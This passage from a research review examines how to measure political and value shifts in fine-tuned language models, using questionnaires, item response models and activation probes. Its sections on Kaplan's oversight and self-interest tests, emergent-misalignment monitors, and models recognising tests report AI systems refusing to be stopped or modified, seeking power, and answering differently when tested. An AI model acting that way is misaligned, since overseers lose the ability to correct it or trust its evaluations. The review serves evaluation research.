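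An axis of this kind can also depend heavily on wording. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had models choose between policy proposals on behalf of real survey respondents in Chile, France and Brazil. The prompt described each respondent, and some versions included where they had placed themselves on a numbered left–right scale.

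When the prompt included that number, a statistical classifier could tell from Qwen3-32B's Chilean choices whether a person was on the left or the right 92.5% of the time. Without it, accuracy for the three models tested fell to between 52% and 56%, slightly worse than always guessing the larger group. The left–right axis in the choices therefore came from that number.

Next they checked whether the proposals that divided left from right among real people also did so among the simulated ones. They added the labels "extreme left" and "extreme right" to the scale because the prompts had not indicated which end was left.

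| Correlation between human and simulated divisions | Chile | France | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | −0.44 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Labelled ends | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

In Chile, adding labels of a few words reversed the sign of the correlation, but the labels did not make the simulated people as varied as real ones. In the main comparisons, the variance in simulated people's positions was between 0.4% and 10.5% of the human variance, and in Chile the labels reduced it further. The correlation can be high even when the simulated people differ very little, because it describes which proposals divide left from right.

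The changes that training causes are the variation that matters most for fine-tuning, but there is little direct evidence about their main axis. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on slanted economics answers, it moved in the same political direction on many other subjects, which looks like movement along a left–right line. The two copies of a model that Terry trained on sports both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion, which does not look like movement along that line. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on real conversations mainly made a model more neutral about immigration. Across many ordinary datasets, the largest common change might be in how readily a model takes sides.

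To find out whether fine-tuning shifts values along one dimension or several, a researcher could fine-tune many copies of a model and subtract each copy's original answers from its new ones, item by item. The differences form a table with one row per copy, and the table's principal components are the main directions in which training moves models. The 32 fine-tuned copies that Kamal and colleagues produced would be enough for a first attempt, although they come from only four base models. Changes in the models' internal activations may have yet another main axis.

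A score based on differences between people measures only the part of a model's change that lies along the axis on which those people differ. Among Americans, economic and social views mostly go together, so that axis combines both. If a model moves left on one and right on the other by equal amounts, the two shifts cancel and the score does not change.

### What extra dimensions cost

Scoring each subject separately keeps shifts on different subjects from cancelling out, but each score is based on fewer items. The next table divides 40 items among different numbers of scores. Every item has a = 1.5 and a cutting point at the model's position. The last column uses a stricter significance level to keep the chance of any false alarm across all the scores at about 5%.

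| Scores | Items per score | Minimum detectable shift | With the stricter level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 5 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

Without the correction, testing eight scores would give a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. Asking the same items before and after training lowers all these figures, as it does for a single score. Even so, eight scores from 40 items will still miss most realistic shifts.

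Fitting one dimension to two-dimensional data creates a different problem, because the result can depend on the software. In the Korean data of Lee and colleagues, one-dimensional NOMINATE put the small Democratic Labor Party on the far left and the governing Uri Party near the centre, while a one-dimensional Bayesian item response model put Uri furthest left and moved the Labor members to the right. The same two programs gave almost identical results for the US House.

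A multidimensional model would avoid forcing both parties onto one line, but its axes come without names and the researcher has to choose their rotation. The issue-adjusted model of Gerrish and Blei starts from named subjects instead. In the notation used for the two-parameter model, it is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … − b))).

Here w₁ is the share of the item's text that concerns the first subject, and z₁ is how far the respondent's position on that subject departs from their general position. For the model that moved one unit left on economics and one unit right on social questions, θ would stay at 0, with z = −1 for economics and z = +1 for social questions. The researcher can see that the model did not shift overall and that it shifted in opposite directions on the two subjects.

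Gerrish and Blei used 74 subjects, which would normally be far too many to estimate adjustments for from one legislator's votes. Their prior pulls each adjustment strongly towards zero, so only clear departures remain. This protects against noise, but it could also erase a small shift on one subject, which is what fine-tuning might produce by accident.

The average improvement was small. On hidden votes from the 2009–10 Senate, the typical probability the model gave to the vote cast rose from 83.4% to 83.5%. When the researchers shuffled the subjects among the bills, that probability fell to 83.0%, so the subjects carry some information. The gain can be larger for individual legislators. For Ron Paul, the adjustments raised the share of votes the model classified correctly from 83.8% to 87.9%.

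Extra dimensions may also describe something other than ideology. Many of the largest improvements were on procedural votes, where party members vote together most consistently. Donald Young, an Alaska Republican with an unremarkable general position, stood out mainly for voting against symbolic bills such as those naming post offices. In a language model, a dimension like this could be a reaction to one style of question.

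A researcher who knows in advance which subject matters can lose less sensitivity by giving that subject more items. A company that fine-tunes a model on tax advice could give 30 of its 40 items to economics and 10 to everything else, and name the economic score as the main result before training. It could then detect an economic shift of about 1.0 units, compared with 1.2 under an even split. A shift on the other subjects would have to reach about 1.7 units to be detected.

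## Comparing questionnaire scores with behaviour and internal activations

Adding questionnaire items makes an estimated shift more precise, but it can't show that anything changed outside the questionnaire. Researchers can check for wider changes by comparing a model's scores with what it writes in ordinary tasks, or with the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour in 25 models

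Most earlier comparisons of this kind used personality tests written for people, so a mismatch might only have meant that human traits describe models badly. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis reduced the questionnaire to 100 items measuring five traits. The questionnaire was highly consistent internally, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 for every trait.

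To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from every model. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies on the same five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | Self-description and model ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
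| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The two sets of raters broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions barely predicted either set of ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. Even self-described verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (correlation of 0.12).

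The results for single traits are uncertain. A study of 25 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is about 0.53 or higher. The human ratings of deference and verbosity were so noisy that even perfect self-descriptions would have correlated with them at only about 0.55. The average correlation over the five traits is better evidence, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

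*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that a model may be describing AI assistants in general when it describes itself. The study asked models how often they would do something, such as give up an answer when a user objects, and how often a typical AI assistant would. The models gave different numbers for the two questions, but the change in wording did not affect whose behaviour those numbers tracked.

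Political items differ from these because they usually ask for a position, not a description of behaviour, and a model that agrees with a statement has already expressed a position. Barmettler's comparison of questionnaire answers with referendum votes is closer to the political case, and the answers failed to predict the votes there too. But both studies compared different models. An error that stays the same before and after training cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, so a questionnaire that ranks models badly might still detect a change in one of them. Testing this would take many fine-tuned copies of a model, to see whether those whose scores change most also change most in behaviour.

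In the responsiveness row, self-descriptions agreed better with the judge models than with people (p = 0.04), and differences in length and formatting did not explain the gap. A study that checks a questionnaire only against a language model's judgements of political text could therefore find it valid even if people reading the same replies would disagree.

### Kaplan's calibrated test

Kaplan measured change within a model in self-interest, acceptance of oversight and compliance with harmful requests. The study does not cover ideology, but it is a good example of how to calibrate a before-and-after test.

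The self-interest questions test whether a model turns down money, access or autonomy that its task does not require. The oversight questions test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each set has 30 questions in six paraphrases, and a third set has 35 harmful requests. Another language model classified every reply, and the score is the percentage classified as acceptable, or "aligned". Paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, so Kaplan calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions.

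Kaplan first ran a null test, in which each of 40 versions of the models answered everything twice. Nothing had changed between the two samples, so any difference was noise. The difference on self-interest was typically about 3 percentage points, and its 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected from a 5% error rate. The interval excluded zero in 1 case for oversight and in none for harmful requests.

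Kaplan then created shifts of known origin by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Because fine-tuning can change a model whatever the content, Kaplan compared each result with a copy of the same model trained only on correct answers to the same questions. Training on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

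With 30 questions, the minimum detectable shift on self-interest was about 3 to 11 points. It was smallest when the model already gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, because such answers vary little. For the 35 harmful requests, the minimum detectable shift was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' replies and only 2 to 16% came from the classifier, so adding questions would help more than improving the classifier.

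A preliminary run also showed that a single overall score can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. When a copy was trained entirely on harmful advice, its overall score across seven kinds of behaviour fell by an insignificant 2.6 points, but its self-interest score fell by about 18.

### A shift that reasoning hides

Qwen3.5-9B can reason at length before it answers, or answer directly. The table shows the change in its self-interest score, in percentage points, relative to the copy trained on correct advice.

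| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama (no reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

When 75% of the training data was harmful, the same fine-tuned model's score shifted by 1.2 points with reasoning on and 30.4 points with it off. Anyone who tested it only with reasoning on would have concluded that the training had almost no effect.

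Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, because reasoning also raised the reference copy's score from 87.8% to 96.6%. With reasoning off, fully harmful training lowered the score from 87.8% to 44.8%, a fall of 2.2 in log-odds, the scale that item response models use. The same fall from 96.6% would end at about 76%, a drop of 20 points. The ceiling therefore accounts for most of the gap between the 42.9-point drop with reasoning off and the 12.1-point drop with reasoning on. At 75% harmful, the same calculation predicts a drop of about 12 points with reasoning on, but the observed drop was only 1.2, so something besides the ceiling must have hidden that shift.

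In a separate run with 75% harmful training data, only 256 tokens of reasoning cut the shift from 20.9 points to 4.7. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots of the same length also seemed to hide some of the shift, though this result is less certain. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Alternatively, reasoning may give the model's original safety training more influence. Fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included would test the first explanation.

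The 1.2-point figure may be slightly too low because, when the model ran out of tokens before answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. In the run that cut long reasoning short and kept the answer, the shift at 75% harmful was 4.4 points even with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

### What carries over to ideology scaling

A null test transfers directly to questionnaire scores. A researcher can give each copy of a model the same questionnaire twice, estimate θ each time and check that about 5% of the 95% intervals for the difference exclude zero. Passing would show that the intervals describe sampling noise correctly, but not that the questionnaire measures ideology. The self-descriptions in Contreras's study were almost perfectly repeatable and still failed to predict behaviour. The null test also leaves out variation between training runs. To estimate that variation, Kaplan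 trained second copies at two of the doses, 75% and 100% harmful.

A study of ideology can also use a reference copy, and the balanced copy that Graham and colleagues trained is a political version of one. Kaplan needed only one series of doses because there was an agreed aligned answer to move away from. A study of ideology needs both a left-wing and a right-wing series, and a questionnaire on which the untrained model scores far enough from both ends to move either way.

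Kaplan's treatment of null results is also worth copying. Kaplan reports no detectable shift at 75% harmful and gives a bound on its size, with the 90% interval within 3 points of zero. A fine-tuning study could report that any shift in θ is probably smaller than, say, 0.4 units. Like Kaplan's, this bound would hold only for the settings tested, so a reasoning model should be measured separately with reasoning on and off.

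Shifts are better compared in log-odds than in percentage points. A fall from 97% to 85% and one from 56% to 44% are both 12 points, but the first is more than three times as large in log-odds. An item response model accounts for this difference for each item.

### How to read an activation

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations, so moving an activation along that direction strengthens or weakens the concept.

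One way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the average is (4, 6) under prompts that tell the model to be honest and (1, 2) under prompts that tell it to lie. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the honesty direction, (0.6, 0.8). An activation's reading is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction, so the reading for (1, 2) is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. If fine-tuning changes that activation to (0, 1), the reading falls to 0.8, a shift of −1.4.

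In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used internal activations to track seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, during fine-tuning. For each trait, they found a direction in the model's activations from 300 examples recorded before fine-tuning, half with the model instructed to show the trait and half with it instructed to do the opposite. They then tracked the average reading along each direction on 115 neutral prompts as training progressed. They trained four models on several datasets, some meant to cause harmful behaviour and some harmless.

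One axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in how the seven readings changed. Movement along this axis meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. The figure covers only changes in seven correlated traits, none of them political. When the activations were not first projected onto those traits, the main axis explained 37% to 78% of the change, depending on the model.

Harmless training also moved the readings along the same axis. In Llama and Gemma, training on school mathematics moved them in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. The researchers also trained copies of each model on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Safe training moved Llama's readings 72% as far as dangerous training did, but at most 0.46% of any model's answers were misaligned after safe training, compared with 7.4 to 26.4%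 after dangerous training.

A large movement along the main axis is weak evidence of harm. A detector using only that axis missed 18.9% of the checkpoints at which more than 6% of answers were misaligned. Using all seven readings reduced this to 1.8%, with false alarms on 2.0% of the safe checkpoints. That accuracy depends on calibration, as the same kind of detector missed every dangerous checkpoint in a larger Qwen model when it was not recalibrated. The detector also rarely gave early warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the behavioural test in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four.

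Kaplan used the same method on the medical copies of Qwen. When 75% of the advice was harmful, the power-seeking reading and the self-interest score with reasoning off had both made 71% of their full shift. The activations showed a change that did not appear in the ordinary answers. But training on correct advice also moved the reading, by about twice as much as the harmful content added, without making the model's behaviour less aligned. Copies trained with different seeds also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. Both problems would affect a political reading, so it would need balanced reference copies and repeated training runs, as a questionnaire does.

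### Probes trained on lawmakers' positions

A researcher who already has scores for some texts or speakers can find a direction by regression, and the fitted formula is called a probe. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians and recorded the activations just before the statement began. They then trained probes to predict each politician's position on DW-NOMINATE, a later version of NOMINATE. For politicians left out of training, the best probes' predictions had rank correlations of about 0.85 with the real positions, compared with about 0.15 with shuffled positions.

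Much of this could come from recognising each politician's party. Suppose two equally large parties have real positions that do not overlap. A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would already have a rank correlation of 0.75. Reaching 0.85 would take a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party. Zhang (2026), in the thesis *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, also points out that these scores are strongly correlated with party.

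Party labels alone can't explain the probes' results, because the same probes also worked on news outlets. When the models wrote as 400 outlets, the probes' readings correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' slant, which is good evidence of a general left–right direction. But in both tests the probes measured the politics of a speaker the model was imitating. A model needs such a direction to imitate both parties well, whatever positions it takes without an assigned role.

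Researchers can also test whether a direction affects behaviour by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes, a method called steering. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used steering to move models' Political Compass answers in several languages. In an earlier paper also titled *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) used probes trained on DW-NOMINATE scores and found that steering can have quite different effects in other tasks.

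In one of Zhang's tasks, the models labelled 240 political statements as liberal, neutral or conservative. Steering Llama 2 7B to the left made it label more of them conservative, as if the labels were relative to its new position. Llama 3.1 8B mostly did the opposite. These directions follow Zhang's text and chart, but the stated coding of the labels would reverse the signs of the reported correlations. In another task, the models simulated how a liberal or conservative would vote in 2020. The simulated liberals chose Joe Biden almost regardless of steering. Steering Llama 2 to the right made its simulated conservatives more likely to choose Biden.

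A direction can therefore predict lawmakers' positions accurately but predict poorly how a model will handle a particular political task. Labelling political text may also be separate from taking positions. Sakhawat and colleagues asked 26 models, nearly all of them left-leaning on questionnaires, to label the slant of about 1,000 news articles. The models frequently labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. If they had judged the articles relative to their own positions, as Llama 2 seemed to, they should have labelled the neutral ones as right-leaning.

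A single direction can also mix several political concepts, so Hu, Yang and colleagues use several directions in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*.

### Partisan structure behind balanced text

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the activations of the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using a probe derived from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. A positive reading means the activation resembles those of Republican tweets. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be…". The base model often continued them in a partisan voice, on either side, while the instruct model gave balanced summaries.

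| Reading on 84 prompts | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Range | −0.50 to 1.25 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Tam then broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Five features corresponded to political content, such as attacks on Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns. On these prompts, they were sometimes active in the base model but never in the instruct model. When Tam added two of these features to the models' activations, the base model's text became partisan but the instruct model's stayed balanced.

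Tam concludes that alignment training left the partisan structure in place but stopped it from affecting the text the model writes. The steering results support this for single features. But the structure must still have some effect, because Tam's earlier work reversed some of the same instruct model's stances by steering it along the whole partisan direction. Tam also argues that the instruct model's representations still respond, because steering moved the partisan reading equally in both versions. That result was guaranteed, since adding a fixed amount along a direction always changes the reading by the same number.

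Tam acknowledges another limit of the comparison between versions. The probe came from the instruct model's activations, so its readings of the base model can't be taken as left or right. The drop in spread from 0.24 to 0.07 may partly reflect a change in what the direction means.

The instruct model's readings also show how misleading a probe can be. Republican tweets averaged 0.08 on this scale, so taken at face value, a model writing balanced summaries looked more Republican than the average Republican tweet. The feature that contributed most to the reading tracked stylistic traits (numbered points, formal language and cited sources) that happened to be more common in Republican tweets. Tam attributes most of the remaining offset to the average position of the tweets, a constant of 0.11. This explanation looks incomplete because the two parties' tweets averaged −0.09 and 0.08, so their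 overall mean cannot be as high as 0.11.

Fine-tuning that taught a model to write numbered lists could therefore shift this reading to the right. A questionnaire would not have this error, although it has others.

### Models that recognise a test

A model might answer a questionnaire differently because it recognises that it is a questionnaire. Two judge models rated how likely Kaplan's questions were to come from a test, giving an average of 6 out of 7. Political questionnaires probably look no more natural. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) reports that language models separate templated political prompts from real ones more sharply than people do.

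Evidence is mixed on whether models answer differently when they recognise a test. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models that recognised a personality test gave more socially desirable answers. Kaplan cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. In Kaplan's own data, answers to the questions that looked most like tests shifted no more or less than answers to the others. This is weak reassurance, because with 30 questions the analysis could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.5 or more.

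A model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, so counting mentions of a test gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) treats its counts this way. It also distinguishes models that merely mention a test from those that write that they are changing their answer because of it, since only changing the answer directly affects a score.

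If a model recognises that it is being tested equally often before and after fine-tuning, the effect largely cancels out of the comparison, but training can change how often this happens. Kaplan's medical copies mentioned being tested on 11 to 15% of questions, and a copy trained on risky financial advice did so on 34%. If political fine-tuning had a similar effect, a model might become more guarded on the Political Compass while its ordinary writing moved to the right. Requests taken from real use would be harder to recognise as tests. Activations may also be affected, because a model that recognises a questionnaire may process it differently. Neutral prompts like those of Nghiem and colleagues reduce this risk.

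### When the measures disagree

If fine-tuning moves a model's partisan reading to the right but leaves its questionnaire score unchanged, the shift may be real but hidden by the test conditions. If so, it should appear when the researcher changes those conditions, for example by turning reasoning off or asking for an opinion piece. Kaplan's 75% copy fits this explanation well, because its behaviour with reasoning off agreed with its activations.

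The questionnaire may instead be at fault. It may have too few items near the model's position, or its scores may mainly reflect a habit such as agreeing. Training copies of the model on known, increasing numbers of right-wing answers would test this. If the copies write increasingly right-wing articles but their questionnaire scores don't change, the questionnaire is a poor measure of that shift.

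Alternatively, the two measures may describe different things, such as how a model represents political speech and which side it takes. Tam's results fit this explanation at least as well as they fit a hidden partisan identity. A direction that separates Republican from Democratic text can exist in a model that favours neither party. It shows that the model can produce both kinds of text, which matters for how easily a prompt or further training could make it partisan. If ideology is defined by behaviour, the instruct model's expressed position on those 84 prompts was still balanced.

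The measures can also disagree when only the questionnaire score changes. Tam suggests that the left-wing lean reported in other studies may come from forcing models to choose, since the instruct model took no side when it could write freely. That is plausible for this model, but its forced answers still show how it responds when a user demands a one-word answer.

Activations alone can't settle these cases, because researchers choose a direction by how well it predicts something else, such as votes, party labels or instructed behaviour. Any error in those measures carries over into the activation reading. Fine-tuning may also change what a direction represents, so researchers need to recheck any probe trained beforehand. One way is to have the fine-tuned model imitate politicians whose positions are known and see whether the probe still puts them in the right order. If it doesn't, researchers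 can't interpret a change in the reading as a move to the left or right.
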